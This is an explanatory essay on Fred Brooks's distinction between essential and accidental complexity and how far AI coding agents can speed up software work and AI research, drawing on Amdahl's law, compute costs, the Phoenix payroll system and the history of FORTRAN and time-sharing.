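# Does AI coding remove the essential complexity of software, and what does that mean for automated AI research?

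## What "essential complexity" means and why it bears on AI research

Essential complexity is the part of software's difficulty that comes from the problem and the program's conceptual design, whatever tools programmers use. Accidental complexity comes from the languages, tools and machines of the day, and better ones could remove it. The computer scientist Fred Brooks drew the distinction in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) to explain why software costs were not falling as hardware costs were. He took both terms from Aristotle, and "accidental" has confused readers ever since. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined* (1995), Brooks explained that he meant something close to "incidental", not a matter of chance or bad luck.

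The distinction matters again because AI now writes much of the code at the companies that build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the share at more than 80 per cent at one of them. Some people at these companies expect AI to take over AI research as well. How far that can go depends partly on which kind of difficulty AI coding tools remove.

### A payroll program

Some of the difficulty of writing a monthly payroll program has nothing to do with pay. The programmer has to get the language's syntax right, reconcile the date formats of two libraries, and track down a crash caused by a memory-handling mistake. Programmers in the early 1950s faced far more of this difficulty because they worked in terms of registers and machine instructions. All of this difficulty is accidental, and each generation of tools has removed some of it.

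Other difficulties would exist in any programming language. Somebody has to decide, or find out who already decided, what the company owes someone who goes from part-time to full-time in the middle of the month, while on sick leave, a week before a raise takes effect, and whether overtime counts towards holiday pay. The answers also have to be consistent with each other. A complete set of answers is a specification, a statement of exactly what the program must do. Brooks thought the hardest single part of the job was "deciding precisely what to build". He wrote that clients usually do not know what they want in enough detail, and cannot know it until they have tried some version of the product.

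Fixing a bug can involve either accidental or essential complexity. If the program crashes because of a memory error, the flaw is in how the programmer expressed the design. If it underpays people on sick leave because nobody thought of that case, the flaw is in the design, and code that implemented the design perfectly would still underpay them.

Real payrolls can be far more complicated than this. In 2016 the Canadian government launched Phoenix, a commercial package adapted to pay about 290,000 employees. The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) reported that the system had to contain more than 80,000 pay rules, largely because the government had more than 105 collective agreements with its unions. By June 2017, pay errors totaled over 520 million Canadian dollars. Phoenix is a good illustration of the essential difficulty Brooks described, but its errors are a poor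 measure of that difficulty because staff cuts also contributed to them. The government had replaced some 1,200 pay advisers with 460 before the launch.

### The four essential properties

Brooks named four properties of software that he considered inherent, and Phoenix has examples of at least three.

The first is complexity. A taller building mostly repeats the same floor, but programmers merge similar parts of a program into one, so a bigger program has more *different* parts. These parts also interact, and the complexity of the whole grows faster than its size. Physicists can learn a lot from models that leave out messy details, but a payroll program has to include them to pay people the right amount.

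Brooks used "conformity" to mean that software has to fit institutions and other systems that different people designed at different times, often for no reason a programmer could reconstruct. Phoenix had to exchange data with 34 separate human resources systems. The department in charge added more than 200 custom-built programs to handle those connections and the pay rules. Redesigning Phoenix alone could not have eliminated the other 34 systems.

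Software is also under constant pressure to change, which Brooks called changeability. People find new uses for a program that works, and a successful program outlives the machines it was written for. In 2017, new collective agreements gave Canadian public servants raises backdated by up to four years. Staff had to enter almost 40 per cent of these raises by hand because the Phoenix pay system could not process them automatically.

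Invisibility, the last of the four, means that a program has no natural picture. An architect and a client can look at a floor plan together and spot a missing door. A program takes several overlapping diagrams to show the flow of control, the flow of data and which parts depend on which, and even then it is hard to see the whole. This hinders one person's thinking, and communication between people even more.

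Essential complexity can be reduced by simplifying the problem that the software has to solve. Brooks gave payroll as an example. In 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. Buyers of $50,000 office machines in the 1980s could not, so they bought a standard package and changed their payroll procedures to suit it, which made the problem simpler. The Canadian government has found it harder to simplify its payroll. The Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system*, published in 2026, describes slow progress in simplifying the pay rules, on which the government and the unions had not reached a consensus. The replacement for the Phoenix pay system must handle whatever rules remain after negotiations, so it will need add-ons costing at least 4 million dollars a year.

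### What Brooks predicted

Brooks's 1986 prediction, which is narrower than its reputation, was that "no single development, in either technology or management technique" promised by itself even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. But he thought a disciplined effort to develop and combine the innovations already under way should yield a tenfold gain. In 1995 he judged that this hope had been, if anything, too optimistic.

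The prediction only covered the period up to 1996, so no coding tool of the 2020s can refute it. But the reasoning behind it has no time limit, and people now apply that reasoning to AI. Brooks argued that conceptual work already took up too much of the total for any tool aimed at the rest to give a tenfold gain, and that building software would "always be hard" because of what software is. If a single AI tool did give a tenfold gain, it would cast doubt on that argument, or at least on one of its premises.

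### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps to reach a given goal. It consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and ordinary software, often called a harness, which turns the model's output into actions on a computer.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the model and the harness work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. The harness runs any tool requested, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies with a final message.

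Suppose someone tells an agent to fix the failing tests in the payroll program. Following the pattern described in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent might run the tests, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again to see whether its change worked. Earlier assistants suggested a few lines for a programmer to paste in.

The agent checks its work against the tests, so if a test contains the wrong rule for holiday pay, the agent can make every test pass and the staff will still get the wrong money. But the loop doesn't restrict an agent to accidental work. The same agent could read the collective agreement, notice that two clauses conflict, and end its turn by asking about them. How well agents do this kind of work has to be measured by experiment.

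### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developers first collect an enormous amount of text and other data, filter it and remove duplicates. In pretraining, a neural network learns by predicting this data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers track its progress by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the network predicts text it has not seen. In post-training, they make the resulting base model useful by training it further on chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. Finally, they connect it to tools and filters and release it as a product.

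AI research and development, or AI R&D, covers all the work of making better models. Anthropic divides it into two broad categories, engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training runs. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next.

Research and engineering alternate within a project. For example, a team might suspect that its models would learn more if the training data contained fewer near-identical web pages. The research starts with deciding to test this idea before twenty others, choosing how large the test models should be, and settling in advance how big a difference would count as a result. Building the filter, running the two training runs and restarting after a chip fails are engineering. If the loss comes out slightly lower, the team returns to research. It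 has to work out whether the improvement came from removing duplicates, from chance, or from the filter also removing junk, and whether the gain would hold in a model a hundred times larger.

Skill at these judgments is called research taste. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems, defines it as deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from the results. The benchmark measures the experimental part by how much machine time it saves, so a researcher with twice the taste of an expert baseline reaches the baseline's score in half the time on the same hardware.

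The split between engineering and research in AI R&D doesn't match well with Brooks's split between accidental and essential work, because both engineering and research include essential work. A system that keeps tens of thousands of chips working in step is an intricate piece of design, essential by any reading of Brooks, while research involves plenty of chores with plotting scripts and file formats. The better match for "deciding precisely what to build" is specification, which is part of both engineering and research, since an experiment needs an exact statement of what it must do just as a program does. One difference is that an employer and a union can, in principle, settle the right holiday-pay rule by talking, but a research team can't settle that way whether an experiment will teach it anything.

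*ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, rates how independently AI handled each of the project's R&D tasks, on a scale that ends at level 5, full autonomy. Running and monitoring experiments and deployment engineering each got a 4. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms got a 2, the level at which AI carries out procedures that humans have specified. These ratings are one team's impressions, agreed by consensus, but they divide the work about where Brooks would have. Outside evidence is uneven. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists software engineering, experiments, replication of earlier research and idea generation among the skills to track, but notes that current evaluations mostly cover tasks related to software engineering.

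### Where compute comes in

AI research needs a lot of expensive compute, the processing power used to train models and run experiments, while payroll programming needs little. Experiments use most of the compute spent on R&D. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of the models it released. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, the shares were about 23 and 12 per cent. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation and models that were never released. The estimates are very uncertain and cover only three companies, but the pattern is the same in all three despite large differences in size and business.

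So if an agent writes the code for an experiment in ten minutes instead of two days, the experiment still takes a week to run on the chips. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up part of a job can never save more time than that part took. Agents might still save chip time indirectly. Denain and Wu point out that research uses chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, and better engineering could recover some of that lost time. The supply of chips also isn't fixed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its budget for 2025.

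In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, such as researchers' labour, can replace another, such as compute. When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding more of one while the other stays fixed can increase output only up to a limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity below 1 between the tasks that make up AI research. It also mentions that compute for experiments may be a strong complement to research labour and could hold progress back.

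### Two questions

In *The Mythical Agent Month*, the programmer Wes McKinney argues that AI so far removes mostly accidental complexity. He calls coding agents probably the most powerful tool ever made for that purpose, but says they leave the design work that "was always the hard part". He says they also add accidental complexity by writing bloated code that later agents struggle with. He would not bet that these limits are permanent. Anthropic thinks the division of work is already changing. In its view, humans still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and research taste "might be just another AI capability" that models lack for a while and then acquire.

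Part of this disagreement is about what "remove" means. A high-level language removes accidental work by making it unnecessary, so nobody has to think about registers any more. No tool can make Canada's 80,000 pay rules unnecessary. But an AI system could do the thinking that the rules require, in which case the complexity would still exist but people would have to deal with much less of it. Brooks's essay is about tools that help a human designer, and in 1995 he described the essence of the work as "mental crafting". The two readings disagree about whether that crafting has to happen in a human mind.

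The other question is how far AI coding can speed up AI research. A speed-up is how many times faster a task, a project or a whole field moves with a tool than without it, and a large speed-up for a task can become a small one for the field. Much of the interest in this question comes from the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI, with little or no human work. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. If agents write nearly all of a company's code while people choose the experiments, that is not recursive self-improvement, even if the company moves several times faster as a result.

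Knowing whether AI coding removes essential complexity does not settle what it means for automated AI research. If accidental work takes up most of a researcher's week, an AI that can do only that work would still speed up research a good deal. Even an AI with excellent research taste would still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

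## The argument that tools can remove only part of the work

Brooks's case against a tenfold gain is simple arithmetic applied to a claim about how programmers spend their time. It has four steps:

1. The time a task takes is the sum of the times its parts take.
2. Better tools shorten only the accidental parts.
3. The essential parts now take most of the time.
4. So even a perfect tool can't shorten the whole task very much.

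Brooks wrote the sum as a "productivity equation":

Time of task = Σᵢ (Frequency)ᵢ × (Time)ᵢ

Each i is one kind of work, such as compiling the program or asking the client about a rule. Frequency is how often that work comes up during the task, and time is how long it takes on each occasion. A tool that makes compiling instant sets one term to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

Amdahl's law turns this into a formula for the speed-up. If a tool makes a share p of the work go s times faster, the whole task goes faster by a factor of

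S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s gets, S can't exceed 1/(1 − p), so for S to reach 10, p has to be at least 0.9. This is why Brooks emphasized nine tenths. Eliminating accidental work completely gives a tenfold gain only if that work takes up at least nine tenths of all effort. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined* he guessed that the accidental share had fallen to "about half or less", which would cap the gain from removing it at a factor of two. He called this figure an opinion, but said the true share was a question of fact that measurement could settle. He also said that none of his critics had put the accidental share as high as nine tenths.

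The programmer James Bennett defends Brooks's argument in *Let's talk about LLMs* (2026) and identifies its two empirical premises: that the distinction between accidental and essential difficulty is real, and that accidental difficulty makes up less than 90 per cent of the total. Bennett accepts both, and would be surprised if removing all the remaining accidental difficulty even doubled productivity in many mature areas of programming. But applying the argument to AI also requires the premise that the tool does none of the essential work, which is less certain for AI than it was for a compiler.

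### A twelve-week project

A rule of thumb for scheduling from Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) shows how the formula works. Brooks gave a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to coding, a quarter to testing components and early versions of the system, and a quarter to testing the complete system. A twelve-week project would therefore have four weeks of planning, two of coding and six of testing.

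| What changes | Weeks left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding goes ten times faster | 10.2 | 1.18 |
| Coding takes no time | 10 | 1.2 |
| Coding and testing go ten times faster | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Coding and testing take no time | 4 | 3 |
| Coding and testing take no time, and planning takes half as long | 2 | 6 |

Once coding is ten times faster, eliminating the remaining coding time would save one more day. Speeding up the whole project tenfold would mean finishing it in 1.2 weeks. Even if coding and testing took no time, planning would have to be a little over three times faster to meet that target.

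Bennett argues that faster coding can shorten a project only a little, because five sixths of the schedule isn't coding. This low limit is correct for a tool that only writes code. A coding agent also runs tests and fixes the problems they uncover, so the threefold limit is fairer for an agent that does those jobs well.

The phases of a schedule also don't correspond neatly to the two kinds of difficulty. Testing a payroll program turns up crashes, which are accidental, and employees the rules don't cover, which are part of the essential difficulty. Testing could take no time only if someone or something had already done much of the essential work. The fractions also come from one manager's experience half a century ago. Brooks added that a third of the schedule was barely enough for a solid specification and left no room for research or exploring totally new techniques, so an AI research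 project would presumably need more.

### When checking the code takes time

Amdahl's law assumes that speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest unchanged. AI-written code can break this assumption, because somebody may have to read it. If r is the extra checking, as a share of the original project's time, the speed-up becomes

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s + r)

The project gets faster only if r is smaller than the time saved on coding. In the twelve-week project, reducing coding time to zero saves two weeks. One week of extra review cuts the speed-up from 1.2 to 1.09, two weeks eliminate it, and three weeks make the project slower than it was without AI.

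Bennett quotes an example from the chief executive of Tailscale, a networking company, in which AI writes a piece of code in 3 minutes instead of 30. The programmer can spend the other 27 minutes reviewing it, which saves no time, or send it straight to a colleague, whose review takes five hours, as before. In the second case, the total falls from 330 minutes to 303, so the whole task is only 1.09 times as fast, although writing the code is ten times as fast. If everyone on the team does the same, the reviewers' queue grows and even this gain may vanish.

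Some of the work can also appear later. In McKinney's own projects, the bloat left by earlier agents became a problem once a program neared 100,000 lines. *Why LLMs can't make your code simpler* (2026) starts from the view that a program is really a theory held by the people who build and maintain it, including their understanding of how the code relates to the real-world problem. On that view, a team that accepts code nobody has thought through has the code but lacks part of the theory, and has to do the missing thinking when something needs to change.

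The formula may also miss savings in coordination. Brooks's law says that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to coordinate, which is 45 pairs in a team of ten and three in a team of three. Casado and Nagaraj (2026), in *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke*, argue that because of AI, this law no longer governs software companies. Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, so he has an interest in the answer. Their argument bears on Brooks's separate claim about silver bullets, because he considered the difficulty of communication a consequence of essential complexity. If three people with agents can replace ten people, much of the time spent on coordination disappears. McKinney expects some of it to return in another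 form, since separate agent sessions can produce contradictory plans that a human has to reconcile.

### Why Brooks dismissed AI

Many people in 1986 expected AI to deliver the tenfold gain, and Brooks considered the idea at length. He borrowed his terms from the computer scientist David Parnas, who had resigned in June 1985 from a panel advising on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned American missile shield. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas explained why he thought the shield's software would never be trustworthy.

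Parnas distinguished two meanings of "artificial intelligence". AI-1 was the use of computers to solve problems that previously required human intelligence. AI-2 was a specific set of techniques, in which programmers study human experts and write the experts' rules of thumb into a program. Brooks agreed with Parnas that AI-1 was not a single technology. The methods for recognising speech had little in common with those for recognising images, and he couldn't see how either would change programming much. He argued that talking to a computer wouldn't help, because the hard part of building software is "deciding what to say, not saying it".

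He was more optimistic about AI-2, or expert systems. He imagined an adviser that could suggest tests or likely causes of a bug, and thought such systems could give inexperienced programmers the accumulated wisdom of the best ones. The difficulty was finding experts who knew why they did things and turning their knowledge into rules.

"Automatic programming", the generation of a program from a statement of the problem, is closer to what coding agents do. Parnas said the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the ones then available. He argued, in essence, that people usually had to specify the method of solution, not the problem. A precise description of a method is already a program. Brooks allowed exceptions such as generators for sorting programs and for solving certain differential equations. These problems had few parameters, a library of known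 methods, and explicit rules, worked out through analysis, for choosing among them. He found it hard even to imagine how this approach could extend to ordinary software.

That last judgment has held up worst, since agents now produce ordinary software from a description. Neural networks also work for both speech and images, which the programmer Dan Luu, in *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020), says refutes a central part of Brooks's case against AI. Writing before coding agents existed, Luu already thought it plausible that a greatly improved GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could make programmers significantly more productive. Language models also avoid the obstacle to expert systems, the need to interview experts, because they learn from huge amounts of existing text and code.

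Parnas's remark still describes spec-driven development, in which a programmer writes a detailed specification and an agent turns it into code. Graham Lee notes in *Essence and accident in language model-assisted coding* that the specification has become the program, written in a higher-level language, as Parnas described. The programmer still makes most of the decisions. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, has revived the term "automatic programming" for writing software with AI. He reports that the same models produce vastly different results depending on the person guiding them. If so, that person still contributes a good deal of the design.

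But suppose a bakery owner asks an agent for a program to pay twelve staff, and the agent asks how to pay someone who works past midnight on a public holiday. The agent is now helping to decide what the program should do. Brooks's argument about expression doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that someone else has already made those decisions. His doubts about AI-1 do cover it, but they rested on the lack of any general method. So No Silver Bullet gives no reason to think a general system couldn't do essential work. Whether current systems do it well is a separate question that theory can't settle.

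### Can anyone know the accidental share?

Luu's main objection, which is not about AI, is that an estimate of how much of programming is accidental would have to count the tasks that nobody attempts because they involve too much friction. An estimate made in 1986 covers only the problems that people then thought worth trying.

One of Luu's two examples from work involved downloading about a terabyte of log files over many connections at once, then parsing and classifying the entries. Luu estimates that in 1986 the code for the downloading alone would have taken more than ten times as long to write. The parsing took a few minutes with a modern language and ready-made libraries, and would have taken at least an hour without them. Even after these gains, Luu considers almost all the remaining work accidental. If the log format had been more uniform, an ordinary search tool would have done the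 job and Luu would not have had to write any code.

The other example was querying around 100 petabytes of data about how efficiently a company's software was running. Each query used roughly a year of one processor's time, spread across enough machines to finish within minutes. Luu estimates that in 1986 each query would have taken about ten Cray-2 supercomputers, and one source says the manufacturer built only 27. No consumer software company would have considered running such a query. Luu finds it unbelievable that the essential part of such work could be more than 1 per cent.

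Amdahl's law compares the time for the same task with and without a tool, but the second example has no time without the tool to compare against. This gap in Brooks's argument applies equally to Bennett's guess, because both cover only the work that programmers take on today. If AI leads people to attempt software they would never have considered, a speed-up measured on last year's tasks will not include that new work.

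The computer scientist David Harel had made a similar complaint in 1992, when he imagined somebody writing *No Silver Bullet* in 1952, just before large gains arrived. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, Brooks replied that one could hardly imagine anybody in 1952 denying that accidental difficulties took up a major part of the effort. But people are poor judges of difficulties they are used to. Luu can easily imagine such a denial, having worked with people this century who said that assembly language, one step above raw machine instructions, was about as productive as anything else.

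Luu's figures are weaker than the general point because they are one programmer's estimates for two tasks, and in both tasks it was fairly clear what the answer should look like, unlike in a payroll program. The figures also depend on how one classifies the work. Luu calls an inconsistent log format accidental. Brooks might have called it conformity, one of his four essential properties, because other people chose the format and no redesign of Luu's script could change it. But if the same company controls both the script and the format, it could fix the format, and then the difficulty looks accidental again. Luu quotes the programmer Michael Feathers, who said that one person's essential complexity is another's accidental complexity. Until people agree on how to classify the work, Brooks's "question of fact" doesn't have a single answer.

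If Luu is right that accidental work makes up far more than nine tenths of some jobs, then a tool that does only accidental work could speed those jobs up more than tenfold. If essential work were 1 per cent of a job, the tool could speed it up at most 100-fold. A very large speedup from AI coding would therefore not prove that AI had done any essential work.

### Cheap code as a way to find out what to build

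Brooks thought some methods could help with the essential difficulty of software, and one he recommended was rapid prototyping. A prototype performs the main functions of the planned system but may be slow, and it usually ignores exceptions and invalid input. It lets the client try out the idea, which helps in writing the specification.

This complicates the division of the twelve-week project, because some of the planning is done by coding. When code takes less time to write, planning can get faster too. Lee thinks assistants reveal essential complexity much faster but don't reduce it. They typically reveal it by building the wrong thing, which shows the user what the instructions left out. In *after forty years still no silver bullet*, Jorge Arango (2026) agrees with Brooks that there is no silver bullet, but thinks language models come closest to being one in prototyping.

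*Software Engineering is Program Search* takes this idea furthest, and argues that Brooks's limits no longer apply. The essay treats software development as a search for the right specification and the right program at the same time, with a different formula for its cost:

cost = candidates evaluated × (generation cost + validation cost)

Generation means producing a version of the program, and validation means finding out whether it is any good. Suppose a team builds three versions, each taking four weeks to write and one week for the client to try, for a total of 15 weeks. If an agent writes each version in a working day, the project takes 3.6 weeks, about four times faster. If the team uses the time saved to try ten versions instead, the project takes 12 weeks, only 1.25 times faster, but the program is probably better.

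The essay's formula has the same form as Brooks's productivity equation, a frequency multiplied by a time, even though the essay talks of escaping Brooks. Amdahl's law still holds, and the client's week now takes up most of the total. The essay does drop the assumption that tools leave the essential part alone, and Brooks would have agreed with dropping it.

Its reply to the problem of slow validation is that test suites, monitoring and load-testing tools are programs too, so agents can also make them with little effort. Bennett's counterexample is the internet company Cloudflare, which used AI to rebuild Next.js, a framework for making websites. Agents reviewed the code and other agents responded to the reviews. The first public release couldn't run even the default Next.js application, and apparently had many security holes. The process had carried over tests feature by feature and missed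 one that checked what happens when a required part of a security-critical file is absent. One poor release can't show that the approach will always fail, but it does show that validation can look finished when a necessary test is missing.

The essay concedes that some knowledge comes only from real users over time, and that nobody can speed up six months of their behaviour. It ends by declining to call AI a silver bullet in Brooks's sense.

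Letting the agent do all the exploring also has drawbacks. Joshi and Fowler (2025), in *Conversation*, agree that the first specification is at best a hypothesis. Unmesh Joshi, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, likes using language models to see several designs quickly. But he says programmers often make design decisions while writing code, through small choices about names and boundaries, and that reviewing finished code is a poor substitute for writing it. He thinks programmers should keep control until the main concepts are stable, then hand over the mechanical coding.

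Daniel Berry, who teaches requirements engineering at the University of Waterloo, tells students a story about a boss who orders the programmers to start coding "while I go find out what the customer wants". His slides ask whether this is a good head start or a bad bet. With AI, the team loses less work if it guesses wrong, provided it is willing to throw the code away. If it keeps building on code based on the wrong guess, it still has to correct that code.

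### What only the client knows

"Deciding what to build" involves both getting information and reasoning, and AI affects the two very differently. Whether overtime counts towards holiday pay, for example, is the company's choice, and no one, however intelligent, can deduce it from the other payroll rules. Reasoning includes noticing that the rules on sick leave and on backdated raises give different answers for the same employee, or working out which unanswered questions matter.

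*No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* (2026) bases its argument on Shannon entropy, which measures how much information it takes to settle an uncertain choice. A yes-or-no question with even odds takes one bit. A short request for a login page leaves many such questions open, and whoever builds the page has to get the answers from somewhere else. In 1995, Brooks wrote that the field needed something like Shannon's theory for the content of programs, but that working it out was beyond him.

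The entropy argument is sound, but it limits AI less than its title suggests. Most login pages are alike, so a model that has seen thousands can fill in most of the details. If it can guess the client's answer to a yes-or-no question correctly nine times out of ten, the missing information falls from one bit to about 0.47. Over a hundred such questions, the model would still get about ten wrong and couldn't identify which ones, so someone would have to check its guesses or it would have to ask the client.

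Brooks wrote that clients usually don't know what questions they need to answer, and that the most important thing builders do for them is to draw out the requirements over many rounds. Only the client can give the answers, but finding the questions is reasoning, and nothing in his argument implies that only humans can do it. Nobody yet has some of the other information needed, such as how staff will react to a new payslip or, in AI research, how an experiment will come out. Even a very clever person or machine would have to run a trial to get it.

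Several writers in 2026 assign nearly all of this work to people. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) argues that AI reduces accidental complexity, but that understanding the problem, defining requirements and validating the result still depend largely on human expertise. It adds that fluent answers can make a model seem to understand more than it does. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) largely agrees, and lists understanding users' needs and negotiating trade-offs among the things AI does not remove. Both take their categories from Brooks, so their agreement with him is not independent evidence that he was right about AI. Arango is more careful, writing that language models can't replace human understanding and judgment "at least not yet". McKinney doesn't see how even a flawless coding agent would make it easier to figure out what to build. That is true by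 definition if the agent only codes, but Anthropic suggests that models may acquire research taste, which would mean they do more than code.

In the twelve-week project, the possible speedup depends heavily on how much of the four weeks of planning is the client's part. Suppose AI instantly did all the coding, all the testing and all the reasoning in the planning. The project would go six times faster if the client's part took two weeks, or twelve times faster if it took one, which would exceed Brooks's limit. Brooks doesn't break down the four weeks in his scheduling rule.

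## What single languages and tools did for programmers

Brooks thought programmers had made their biggest gain when they moved to high-level languages. Until the mid-1950s they wrote almost everything in machine code or assembly language, spelling out the machine's instructions one by one. In a high-level language, the programmer writes something close to a mathematical formula, and a program called a compiler turns it into machine instructions. Brooks wrote in 1986 that most observers, whom he didn't name, credited this change with "at least a factor of five in productivity".

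### Where the factor of five came from

Brooks had used the same number eleven years earlier in *Calling the Shot*, a chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month*, where he explained how he reached it. Fernando Corbató of MIT had reported that the programmers of Multics, a large operating system written in the high-level language PL/I, each averaged 1,200 lines of debugged code a year. At Bell Laboratories, assembly-language programmers averaged about 600 words (roughly, machine instructions) a year on control programs and about 2,200 on language translators. Corbató's figure fell between the two, but each line of PL/I corresponded to three to five handwritten words. Brooks concluded that programmers write statements at about the same rate in any language, and that a suitable high-level language could raise productivity "as much as five times".

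Brooks's highest estimate in 1975, a fivefold gain, had become his lowest by 1986. The 1975 estimate is also rough, because it compares different systems from different organisations. An endnote in *The Mythical Man-Month* cites a handbook on software costs that put the gain at three to one, with wide standard deviations.

Harrison and Adrangi (1986) remarked in *The Role of Programming Language in Estimating Software Development Costs*, published the same year as Brooks's essay, that relatively little work had quantified the effect of programming language on development effort. They analysed 279 US Department of Defense software projects and found that, for a project of a given size, programmers needed less effort in COBOL, FORTRAN or PL/1 than in assembly language. This supports the direction of Brooks's claim but doesn't confirm his figure.

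### What FORTRAN saved

The best figures on a single language are for FORTRAN, which IBM released in April 1957 for its 704 computer. IBM's claims about the language became more modest as people gained experience with it.

When IBM (1954) first described its plans for FORTRAN, it broke down each dollar spent on solving an average problem. Less than 25 cents went on analysis and planning, more than 25 on staff who coded and debugged, about 25 on machine time for debugging, and the rest on machine time for computing the answer. IBM predicted that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging", so solving a problem should cost less than half as much. Amdahl's law uses the same reasoning, but Gene Amdahl did not publish the argument behind it until 1967.

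By the time FORTRAN was released, IBM no longer expected it to eliminate coding and debugging. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) reports that the team had expected to cut this work to less than a fifth of what it had been, and that their own experience bore this out. In their one example, a programmer took a one-day course and then wrote a program in four hours, using 47 statements. The compiler turned these into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The programmer found one mistake, corrected it and got the right answer. He guessed that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. The team warned that a single case chosen by a system's makers is seldom a good measure of its usefulness.

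A year later, Backus (1958) reported in *Automatic Programming* that the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract, had kept careful records of jobs in both FORTRAN and assembly language. Its average cost per debugged instruction was about a quarter as high with FORTRAN. Since the two kinds of program were about the same length, the cost per program fell by about as much. Programming and debugging by hand usually made up between half and three quarters of the total cost of solving a problem, so cutting that part to a quarter reduces the total by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3. Backus added that the elapsed time for programming had often fallen tenfold, but did not say in how many jobs.

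A customer's figures are similar. George Ryckman supervised computer operations at General Motors Research Laboratories when FORTRAN arrived. In *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, he says studies there found that FORTRAN cut programming and coding effort by a factor of 5 to 10. The total cost of a typical assignment, including computer time, fell by a factor of only 2.5. By Amdahl's law, these results are consistent if programming and coding had made up between two thirds and three quarters of the cost. Ryckman gave these figures about two decades later, but they came from measurements made at the time, and General Motors was not selling FORTRAN.

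General Motors left the time for formulating and analysing the problem out of its comparison. For the engineers and scientists who used the 704, that part was often short, because their problems arrived as equations and much of the specification already existed. Backus and colleagues wrote that making a general plan was often a small job compared with coding it. Commercial work was harder to help, and in 1958 Backus noted that the existing languages for business data processing were often too rigid to describe the procedures people wanted. The large early gains therefore come from programming where the essential part was unusually small or already done.

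These comparisons soon stopped being meaningful at General Motors, because programs became larger and more complex and nobody wrote assembly versions to compare. Engineers outside the programming department also started writing their own programs. Ryckman estimated that the laboratory's computer workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have with its own programmers working in assembly language. Cost ratios also leave out programs that might never have been written in assembly. Some users told Backus that their programs, including one that played chess and one that proved geometry theorems, would have been virtually impossible to write if they had also had to deal with machine coding.

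FORTRAN also met a lot of doubt. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalled that earlier "automatic programming" systems had slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten, and that some promoters had credited their systems with almost human understanding. Programmers had concluded that nobody could automate efficient programming. Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, thinks the present debate about AI coding takes exactly the same form. The resistance does look similar, but the work of checking the output is less so. Ryckman remembered that scanning the compiler's output, and either marvelling at it or questioning its sanity, was "great sport" in the early days. Programmers could stop doing this because a compiler translates an exact statement by fixed rules, so once it has proved reliable they can trust it on the next program too.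 A coding agent usually starts from an inexact request and has to fill in the rest, so success on one program is weaker evidence that it will succeed on the next.

### Time-sharing, and the people who tested it

In the 1960s most programmers handed in a deck of punched cards and waited hours for the result, an arrangement called batch processing. While they waited, they forgot what they had been thinking. Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once from terminals and get answers within seconds. Brooks credited it with a major improvement, though a smaller one than that from high-level languages. He expected no further benefit once response time fell below about a tenth of a second, because people stop noticing the delay.

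Brooks admitted that his evidence was thin. *The Mythical Man-Month* gives figures from John Harr of Bell Laboratories for four programs. Programmers wrote only one of them interactively, producing 8,000 instructions per person a year. A smaller batch project of a similar kind reached 4,000, and a larger one produced between 2,100 and 3,400. Brooks inferred that interactive working at least doubled productivity, but with only one interactive program to compare, the difference could as easily have come from the team.

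*Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), by Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. E. Grant, describes an experiment at the System Development Corporation, a military software contractor. Twelve experienced programmers each wrote the same two programs, one to solve algebra problems and one to find a way through a maze. Each person wrote one program at a time-sharing terminal and the other in simulated batch conditions, with a two-hour wait for results. Debugging the algebra program took an average of 34.5 hours at the terminal and 50.2 hours in batch. For the maze program, the averages were 4 and 12.3 hours. Time-sharing therefore made debugging about 1.5 times faster for the algebra program and three times faster for the maze program.

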